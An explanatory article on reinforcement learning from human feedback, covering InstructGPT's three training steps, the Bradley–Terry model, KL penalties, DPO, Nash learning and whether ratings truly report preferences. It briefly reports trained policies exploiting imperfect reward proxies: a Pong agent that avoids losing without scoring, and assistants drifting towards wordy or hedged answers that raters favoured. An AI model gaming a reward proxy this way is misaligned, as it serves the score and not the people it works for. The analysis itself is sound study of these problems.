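# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: ratings as a proxy for human preferences, and the human in the loop of chat assistants

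## How human ratings train a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. In outline, training a chat assistant such as ChatGPT this way starts with people reading two or more answers to the same request and marking which one is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and can then give any new answer a numerical score. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores. Developers adopted the method because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better.

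The score is a proxy, or measurable substitute, for people's preferences. A rating is only a sign of those preferences, which are what people want on reflection. How well the score reflects them depends a good deal on the details of the procedure. So does the sense in which the method keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person's judgement can still change what the system does.

### Predicting text and following a request

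A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers use a very large amount of writing, mostly from the web, to adjust the model so that, given the start of a passage, it assigns a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The result is called a base model. It writes by picking a next token according to its probabilities, appending it, and repeating. A base model learns many facts during pretraining because they help it predict the sentences that state them, but pretraining doesn't reward it for doing what someone asks.

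Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline from a gambling law, and a calendar note for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model trained with RLHF and other later methods, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. A base model may also respond to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany, because a list of questions is plausible text.

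The same thing happened with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave it a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. The team chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior but did not select among the outputs. This is not a mistake by the standard of pretraining, which trains a model to predict the next token on a web page rather than to follow a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". A bigger model gets better at prediction without necessarily getting better at following instructions.

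### Comparisons in place of a written goal

The idea of using comparisons to close such a gap is older than chat assistants. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and changes so as to receive more. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. This method works well when a program can compute the reward, as with points in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks where no program can. For example, nobody knows how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt can lead to behaviour that satisfies the function without doing what the person wanted. A person could give the reward directly, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours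 of experience, which is too much for a person to watch.

So the team trained a neural network to judge behaviour in place of a person. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. Each response took three to five seconds on average. The network learned to predict these choices, the policy learned to maximise the predicted reward, and the contractors then compared clips of the new behaviour.

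On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent. With 5,500 comparisons, the method equalled or beat ordinary training on some games, but on Qbert, with real human judgements, it never cleared the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, and landed upright each time. This took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in under an hour.

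Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, which they said "reduces the cost of human oversight" far enough to make the approach practical. For one Atari game, they estimated about $25 for computing and about $36 for human labour. The saving depends on a learned predictor scoring the rest of the interactions, and one of the paper's tests illustrates the risk. When the team collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The team concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

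In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to summarising Reddit posts, a task where automatic measures of quality agree poorly with human judgement. They trained a reward model on 64,832 comparisons, then used it to train a summariser. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the post writers' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries than the writers did, and controlling for length reduced their lead by about five percentage points.

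### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to many kinds of requests. Their InstructGPT models set the pattern for later assistants. The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how closely each candidate's rankings agreed with the researchers' own. (These workers are usually called labelers or annotators; "rater" covers both.) Most of the prompts, the requests for the model to answer, came from customers trying earlier versions on an OpenAI test page.

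The first step is imitation. Raters wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 further on these, still by next-token prediction. The raters also wrote most of the prompts for this step, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their input as an instruction. After this step, the model answers a question instead of continuing the text.

Stiennon and colleagues had already pointed out that the training objective used for imitation does not distinguish an important departure from the example, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as a synonym. Imitation also shows the model one acceptable answer but no bad ones. Comparisons, in which a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better, supply this missing information. In the second step, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of roughly 33,000 prompts.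 A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were many times more comparisons than prompts.

The team trained the reward model on these comparisons. It started as a language model from the first step, but its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, was replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training widened the gap between the score of the answer the rater preferred and the score of the other. The size of the gap gives the predicted odds that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the assistant had 175 billion, because a smaller model needed less computation and training at the full size could be unstable.

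The third step is the reinforcement learning proper, and no rater takes part in it. The policy is now the language model, seen as a probability distribution over the answers to a prompt. It writes an answer to one of roughly 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm by the name of proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the model's probabilities so that high-scoring answers become likelier. There is a brake on this. The reward model has only seen answers of certain kinds, and Stiennon and colleagues had already added a cost to keep the policy from wandering off to others. In its simplest form, training maximises the average of

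$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ its score, $\pi$ the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy has come to give some answer ten times the probability that the reference model gave it. That answer then pays a cost of $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, hence the name KL penalty. The developers choose $\beta$. A small value makes departures cheap and so lets training chase the score harder.

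The second and third steps can alternate, with raters comparing new answers from the latest policy each time. In practice, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were of answers from models that had been through only the first step, so the reward model was trained on relatively few answers of the kind that reinforcement learning produces. This may matter, given what happened in Pong.

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a few worked examples to signal that an answer was wanted, which is arguably the fairer comparison. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against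 41%), but it did no better on tests of social bias. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took under 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

These percentages mainly measure the choices of raters, which is also what the training aimed at. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just picked up the quirks of the 40 people who had supplied it. It is harder to tell whether the model gave users what they wanted, because the raters had not written the prompts and, as the paper acknowledges, had to guess the intention behind them. Raters were also told to put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since that, in the paper's words, is "what we really care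 about".

The same paper includes a small example of how ratings can differ from what people want. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure, then listed some possibilities. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that raters had therefore probably favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to score such answers highly.

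ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) trained it by the InstructGPT method, adapted for conversation. Trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies at points in their conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch announcement that the chatbot could be fluent but wrong because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to draw on, and that it was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

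Human ratings are now one of several reward signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists them alongside rewards that a program can verify, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem, and scores that a language model gives using a rubric, which are a form of AI feedback. Developers still collect human ratings, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

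### Six premises behind the proxy

At least six premises are needed to argue that training an assistant on human comparisons of answers will make it behave as it should. These premises are largely independent. For example, a rater can report an opinion sincerely and be wrong about the facts, and a score can describe existing answers well and still be a bad target to maximise.

1. Choices between answers fit a model with one score per answer. If people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three numbers could reproduce their choices.
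2. A rating reports a preference. Raters work for pay and under written instructions, and the answer they mark may be the one the instructions favour, or the one that came first to hand, and not the one they would want on reflection.
3. The rater can tell which answer is better. This is easy enough to grant for a backflip. It is less obvious for a legal argument or a long computer program, where the better-looking answer may contain the error.
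4. One score can stand for many people. The reward model learns from the pooled choices of raters who disagree with one another, and then returns the same number whoever is asking.
5. A higher score means more of what people prefer. Reinforcement learning goes looking for high scores, and it may find them in kinds of answer that no rater ever compared.
6. What people prefer is what the assistant should do. Even a perfect measure of preference would leave this open, since a person may prefer an answer that flatters them, or one that helps them at somebody else's expense.

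## From comparisons to a single score

A rater chooses between answers, but a reward model has to score one answer at a time. To get scores from choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people have only compared in pairs. The first assumption behind using ratings as a proxy for human preferences is that people's choices fit this formula.

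### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score $r$. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B then depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues used the model for their video clips and compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

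*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's score plus a random error and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors on different answers are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability that the rater picks a given answer is exactly the one the formula gives.

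To fit the scores to a set of comparisons, developers adjust the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Suppose the reward model scores answer A higher than answer B by 1. The loss on a comparison is then 0.31 if the rater prefers A and 1.31 if the rater prefers B. If 73 raters out of 100 choose A, the total loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1, because a wider gap lowers the loss on those 73 comparisons by less than it raises the loss on the other 27. So the fitted gap reproduces the split among raters, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of them will prefer A.

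Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction and the loss, so adding 5 to both changes neither. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states a somewhat stronger result: adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices or the best policy, even if the amount differs between prompts. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for tax advice therefore doesn't mean that the poem is the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that their raters' example answers averaged 0.

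Raters often disagree in real data. Any two of the raters who supplied the training data for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. If all the pairs of answers had been equally hard to judge, this would mean a split of about 84 to 16 on each pair, or a score gap of about 1.6. The rate of agreement is lower than 84% because two raters agree only when both choose A or both choose B. More likely, some pairs were easy to judge and many others divided raters almost evenly.

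### From scores to a policy

Reinforcement learning then maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^{*}$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. It is the best policy because the objective for a single prompt can be rearranged into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$, where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$ is the divergence of the policy from $\pi^{*}$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer, so PPO and similar algorithms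 approach the solution step by step.

Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with A ahead by 1. The formula makes the odds of A against B equal to $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1 the policy gives A 73% of the time, which is the raters' own split. At β = 0.1 the odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, and B practically disappears. A much closer call also becomes lopsided:

| β | Share of A if 73% of raters prefer it | Share of A if 55% of raters prefer it |
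|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 88% |

The comparisons do not determine β, and developers may well choose a low value. For example, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models with β = 0.1 in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Real training stops before it reaches the exact solution, so the table somewhat overstates the effect. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call this "preference collapse" in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* and point out that such a policy ignores minority preferences.

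Whether a 73% majority should become a near-certainty depends on why the other 27% of raters chose B. If they misread the question, the assistant should always give A, and a low β corrects for their mistakes. But if B was the better answer for people like them, a low β means that users who would have wanted B almost never get it. The score gap is 1 in both cases, so the scores don't show which one applies.

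How often the policy gives each answer also depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives A once in a thousand answers and B the rest of the time. At β = 1, a gap of 1 raises A's share only to about 0.3%, even though most raters prefer A. At β = 0.1, the same gap raises it to 96%. The policy therefore matches the raters at β = 1 only if the reference model gives the two answers equally often.

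### Direct preference optimisation

One can also read the exact solution backwards, from the policy to the score. Solving it for $r$ gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, it drops out of the gap between them. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression in place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss and obtained a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

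$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, with the strongest adjustments for pairs that the assistant currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising, and writing single replies in a dialogue.

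DPO still rests on the Bradley–Terry model, because its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the score written another way. Raheja and Pochhi write that standard RLHF makes two approximations: it turns choices between two answers into scores for each one, and it relies on the reward model for answers unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids only the second. It also handles unanimous data badly. If a pair has only one rating, the preferred answer has won 100% of its comparisons, and the loss keeps falling however far apart the two scores get. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, addresses this by aiming for a fixed margin between the two answers.

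### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that one score per answer is enough to predict every choice, that preferences never form a cycle, and that raters make fewer errors as the gap between two answers' scores grows.

The first of these assumptions is stronger than it looks. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two score gaps of 1 add up, so A must beat C 88% of the time. Real choices may not add up like this, even when everyone agrees on the order. Suppose A2 is a copy of A with one spelling mistake corrected. Nearly everyone will prefer A2 to A, say 99%, which needs a gap of 4.6. Suppose also that B is a quite different answer that raters like exactly as much as A. Since A and B have the same score, the formula predicts that A2 will beat B 99% of the time. But few people who preferred B to A would change their minds over one misspelt word.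 The prediction fails because the derivation by Zeng and colleagues requires independent errors, and a rater who overrates A will overrate A2 by about the same amount.

A single score also reflects how often an answer wins, not how much is at stake. Suppose answer A is slightly more convenient than answer B for 60% of the people who ask a question, and badly wrong for the other 40%. If raters choose as these people would, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although B would do more good overall. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. It shows that the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of winning, rather than their average value to people, when the pairs are drawn evenly and choices depend on something the reward model can't observe,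 such as who is asking.

When people declined to compare a pair of clips, Christiano and colleagues left that pair out of the formula. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

#### Cycles

The assumption that has drawn the most criticism is that choices never run in a circle. It is easy to construct a case where they do. Take three answers to a medical question and rank them on three attributes:

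| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A rater who picks whichever answer is better on more attributes will prefer A to B for its accuracy and brevity, B to C for its accuracy and clarity, and C to A for its clarity and brevity. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

A cycle can also arise when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy, another only about clarity and a third only about brevity. Each has a consistent ranking of the three answers, but two out of three raters can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to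 add up to 2.08. But they always add up to zero, because the cycle ends at the score where it started. The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore lowest when all three answers have the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

That result assumes that raters see all three pairs equally often. If they never compare C with A, the scores fit the remaining data perfectly, with A ahead of B by 0.69 and B ahead of C by 0.69, and the model predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time. In fact, C would win two times out of three. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't capture people's preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on which answers the raters compared. This matters for RLHF because training changes the answers that the policy produces, so scores fitted to the old answers may be wrong for the new ones even if the raters haven't changed.

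Papers differ in how they support the claim that people's preferences form cycles. Raheja and Pochhi treat cycles as established and explain them much as above, by different attributes deciding different comparisons. Munos and colleagues are more cautious. They describe cycles within one person as a long-standing research question, citing 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, and base their argument on cycles that appear when many people's preferences are pooled. Tsai and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues (2025) that cycles are very likely under one mathematical model of preferences, but this result doesn't measure how often cycles occur in raters' actual choices.

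The way developers collect ratings can also hide cycles. The InstructGPT raters ranked several answers at once, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the same rater's choices on separate pairs would have formed one. When cycles appear in comparison data, analysts usually treat them as noise around one true ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that they can instead come from mixing several orderings, each consistent in itself. The paper studies choices made by language models, but the point about mixing would also apply to a pool of human raters.

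Most statistical theory is of little help here because it assumes that the data follow the Bradley–Terry model and shows that fitting then recovers the right scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) instead examines which sets of comparisons the model can represent.

#### Errors on easy pairs

Under the formula, a rater almost never gets an easy pair wrong. With scores 5 apart, the chance of choosing the worse answer is 0.7%, and with scores 10 apart it is about 1 in 22,000. But anyone can click the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person's reply was random. Half of the random replies will be right by luck, so the predicted chance of choosing the better answer never rises above 95%, however far apart the scores are.

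The correction reduces how much one slip can disturb the scores. If the gap is 10 and a rater picks the wrong answer, the loss is 10 under the plain formula and 3 with the correction. Without it, a few slips pull the scores of good and bad answers together. If raters click wrongly on 5% of the obvious pairs, the best-fitting gap is 2.9, no matter how much better one answer is. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues published for InstructGPT doesn't include this correction. This failure is probably the least harmful of the three, since it narrows the gaps between scores without changing the order of the answers, and at a low β a gap of 2.9 is still more than enough to make the policy choose the better one.

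### Learning from preferences without a score

Munos and colleagues propose dropping the single score. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a preference model that takes two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the model compares answers in pairs, it can represent cyclic preferences. With enough data, its estimate for a pair also doesn't depend on which other answers raters saw.

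Without scores to maximise, the method looks for a policy that does well in a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, each policy writes an answer, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the medical example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, which no policy can beat on average. Always giving A is not an equilibrium, because a policy that always gives C beats it two times out of three.

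The paper uses a similar cycle to argue that its solution suits a divided population better. Suppose three groups, making up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, produce the cycle. The Bradley–Terry scores are then almost equal, but one answer is slightly ahead, and a policy that only maximises the score gives that answer every time. If the smallest group grows until it is slightly larger than the others, the policy switches to always giving a different answer. The equilibrium policy gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and these shares shift gradually as the groups change.

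This contrast is fair for a policy trained with no KL penalty, as in the example. With β = 0.1 and three answers that were equally likely at the start, the exact solution gives the leading answer about 45% of the time, so the policy favors that answer but still often gives the others. The penalty cannot restore the information about the cycle, which the scores have already lost.

The Nash-MD algorithm trains a language model this way by having the current policy write one answer and an opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the reference model, write the other. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first answer wins, again with a KL penalty. In a summarisation test judged by Google's PaLM 2 Large, the best version beat an RLHF-trained model 60% of the time, while a version that played only against itself won 49%. Munos and colleagues warn against concluding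 that their method is better, because one method used a preference model and the other a reward model, and either model may have been better trained.

Finding an equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. Many methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium, while the latest policy may keep circling it. Averaging the policies would require storing dozens of copies of a large language model, which is impractical. Nash-MD has a proof that the latest policy converges, but the proof assumes a policy that stores a separate probability for every answer, which a neural network does not do. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a more realistic kind of policy. It finds that simple self-play can be unstable and adds a stabilising step, with a proof that the final policy then converges with high probability.

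Other successors change how a method represents preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on a model that describes each answer by several numbers instead of one. It separates the part of people's preferences that a ranking can express from the cyclic part, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the comparisons as a network, with a weighted link between each pair of answers. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning beyond chat to models that generate images.

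The practical results are harder to interpret. Tsai and colleagues, for example, rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method whose theoretical version converges on average to the equilibrium, and tested its practical version on two small models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated them along with an answer of its own. They then trained the model on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts, the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of comparisons reached 37.0%.

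The practical version brings back the single score, so this gain shouldn't be credited to dropping it. GPT-4o rated each answer on a scale from 0 to 6, and ratings on one scale cannot form a cycle. The training step then used the DPO loss, with all its assumptions. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical procedure doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees. The gain seems more likely to have come from using fresh answers in every round and from including GPT-4o's own answers. In a separate test, removing GPT-4o's answers lowered the win rate by several points. The results also call for caution because GPT-4o was the rater, the opponent and the judge, each result comes from a single training run, and the answers grew much longer. The average answer from the second model, Mistral 7B, grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506.

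In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), even a perfect equilibrium guarantees only a win rate of one half against any other model that returns a single answer. In the medical example, the policy meets this standard by choosing at random, with the same odds for everyone whatever they prefer. Someone who wants the most accurate answer therefore gets it one time in three, and so does someone who wants the shortest.

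Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that Nash learning still optimises an average. A policy that wins often but sometimes gives a disastrous answer can have the same win rate as one that never gives such answers. They change the game so that each player's objective also accounts for its bad outcomes, and report better results on safety with no significant loss in the overall win rate. Their method optimises the policy more cautiously against the learned preferences, but those preferences still come from the same comparisons.

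## Whether a rating reports a preference

Every method in the previous section starts from a record of which of two answers a rater clicked on. The rater may click on "A is better" because they like A more, because they think the user wanted A, because the instructions favour A, or because they are in a hurry and A looked better at a glance. The second premise treats all of these clicks as reports of a preference.

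Suppose a user types "write a text to my landlord, heatings broken again". Answer A is two polite sentences asking for a repair this week. Answer B is 150 words long and includes the dates of three earlier breakdowns, a paragraph on the landlord's duty to repair, and a deadline. The user gave no dates, so the model made them up.

| What the click expresses | Why | Click |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own taste | The rater has had bad landlords and would send the firm letter | B |
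| A guess at what the user wanted | "Text" suggests something to send from a phone | A |
| The instructions | A rule against invented details outweighs completeness | A |
| Haste | B looks as if more work went into it | B |

The two things in each of the other pairs can differ just as easily. A rater who likes short messages would choose A as a matter of taste. A rater whose instructions put helpfulness first could defend B, since the user can correct the dates and keep the rest. In both cases, the reward model learns only which answer the rater chose.

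### What raters are asked to do

InstructGPT's raters had to guess what customers meant by their prompts, though Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Raters answering this question have to imagine themselves as the user, so their answers mix their own preferences with guesses about the user's.

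The instructions for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but raters could still choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. The training instructions had put helpfulness first, so a rater with unchanged tastes could have chosen B in the landlord example during training and A in the evaluation, and followed the instructions both times. In such cases the label (the recorded choice) shows how well an answer fits a policy that OpenAI wrote.

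Some people depart from their own judgement without being told to. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their responses when they believed a system would learn from them. Participants sometimes overrode their own view to teach the system a norm.

If people rated answers to their own prompts, they would not have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted, but they might favour answers that agree with them. Lambert, inspired by the InstructGPT co-author John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the answers. Reading strangers' prompts remains part of the work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information,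 to improve OpenAI's models.

### How often raters agree

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training raters is similar to other reported rates. The second group of raters, who supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3% of comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues found 73% agreement between researchers judging summaries. OpenAI's screening test had a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with the researchers, but it probably doesn't explain the training raters' figure, because the second group agreed more often without taking the test.

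Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can predict the choices of raters outside its training data. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, against 72.4% for raters in the training groups. Both figures have a ceiling below 100%. Leaving ties aside, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match at most 84% of individual choices, as worked out earlier, and only 73% if raters were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

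Ratings have a good deal in common, and a reward model can learn much of it, but what they share isn't necessarily a preference. Raters will also agree with one another if they all follow the same instructions or all click on the longer answer.

Nor does disagreement show that someone was careless. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why, allowing several causes for each:

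| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Raters who chose different answers may well have all been reporting real preferences. That would be a problem for pooling their votes, but not for the premise that a vote reports a preference.

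### Asking the same person twice

If a rating reflects a preference the person already has, that person should give much the same rating when asked again. Few datasets allow this check, because developers rarely pay anyone to compare the same two responses twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days with their earlier choices hidden. Choices of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing their models. Lambert notes that raters often mark how much better an answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but that developers then commonly reduce the mark to a plain win or loss. In training, slight preferences then count as much as strong ones and can no longer be filtered out.

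In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases twice per session over three to five sessions. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their response to the same case 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some had simplified how they decided, taking fewer factors into account, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer would presumably want to follow the first kind of change if it came from reflection and ignore the second, but couldn't tell them apart from the choices alone.

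Ratings also depend on the form of the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Each student scored the answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between them. The preference implied by a student's scores matched their direct choice (A, B or no preference) only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when both chose directly (59%). Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, and outright reversals made up about 12%. The pairs that divided students in one format were mostly not the ones that divided them in the other, so whether a pair is difficult to judge depends partly on how the question is asked.

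Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the wording of the question they asked participants, who compared short drives in a game where a vehicle collects coins on the way to a goal. One drive can earn more points while the other shows better decisions, so "better" could refer to the points or the decisions. The new wording moved people's choices towards the intended standard, though the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. The distinction between results and decisions rarely applies to a single chat answer, but "which answer is better?" is at least as vague.

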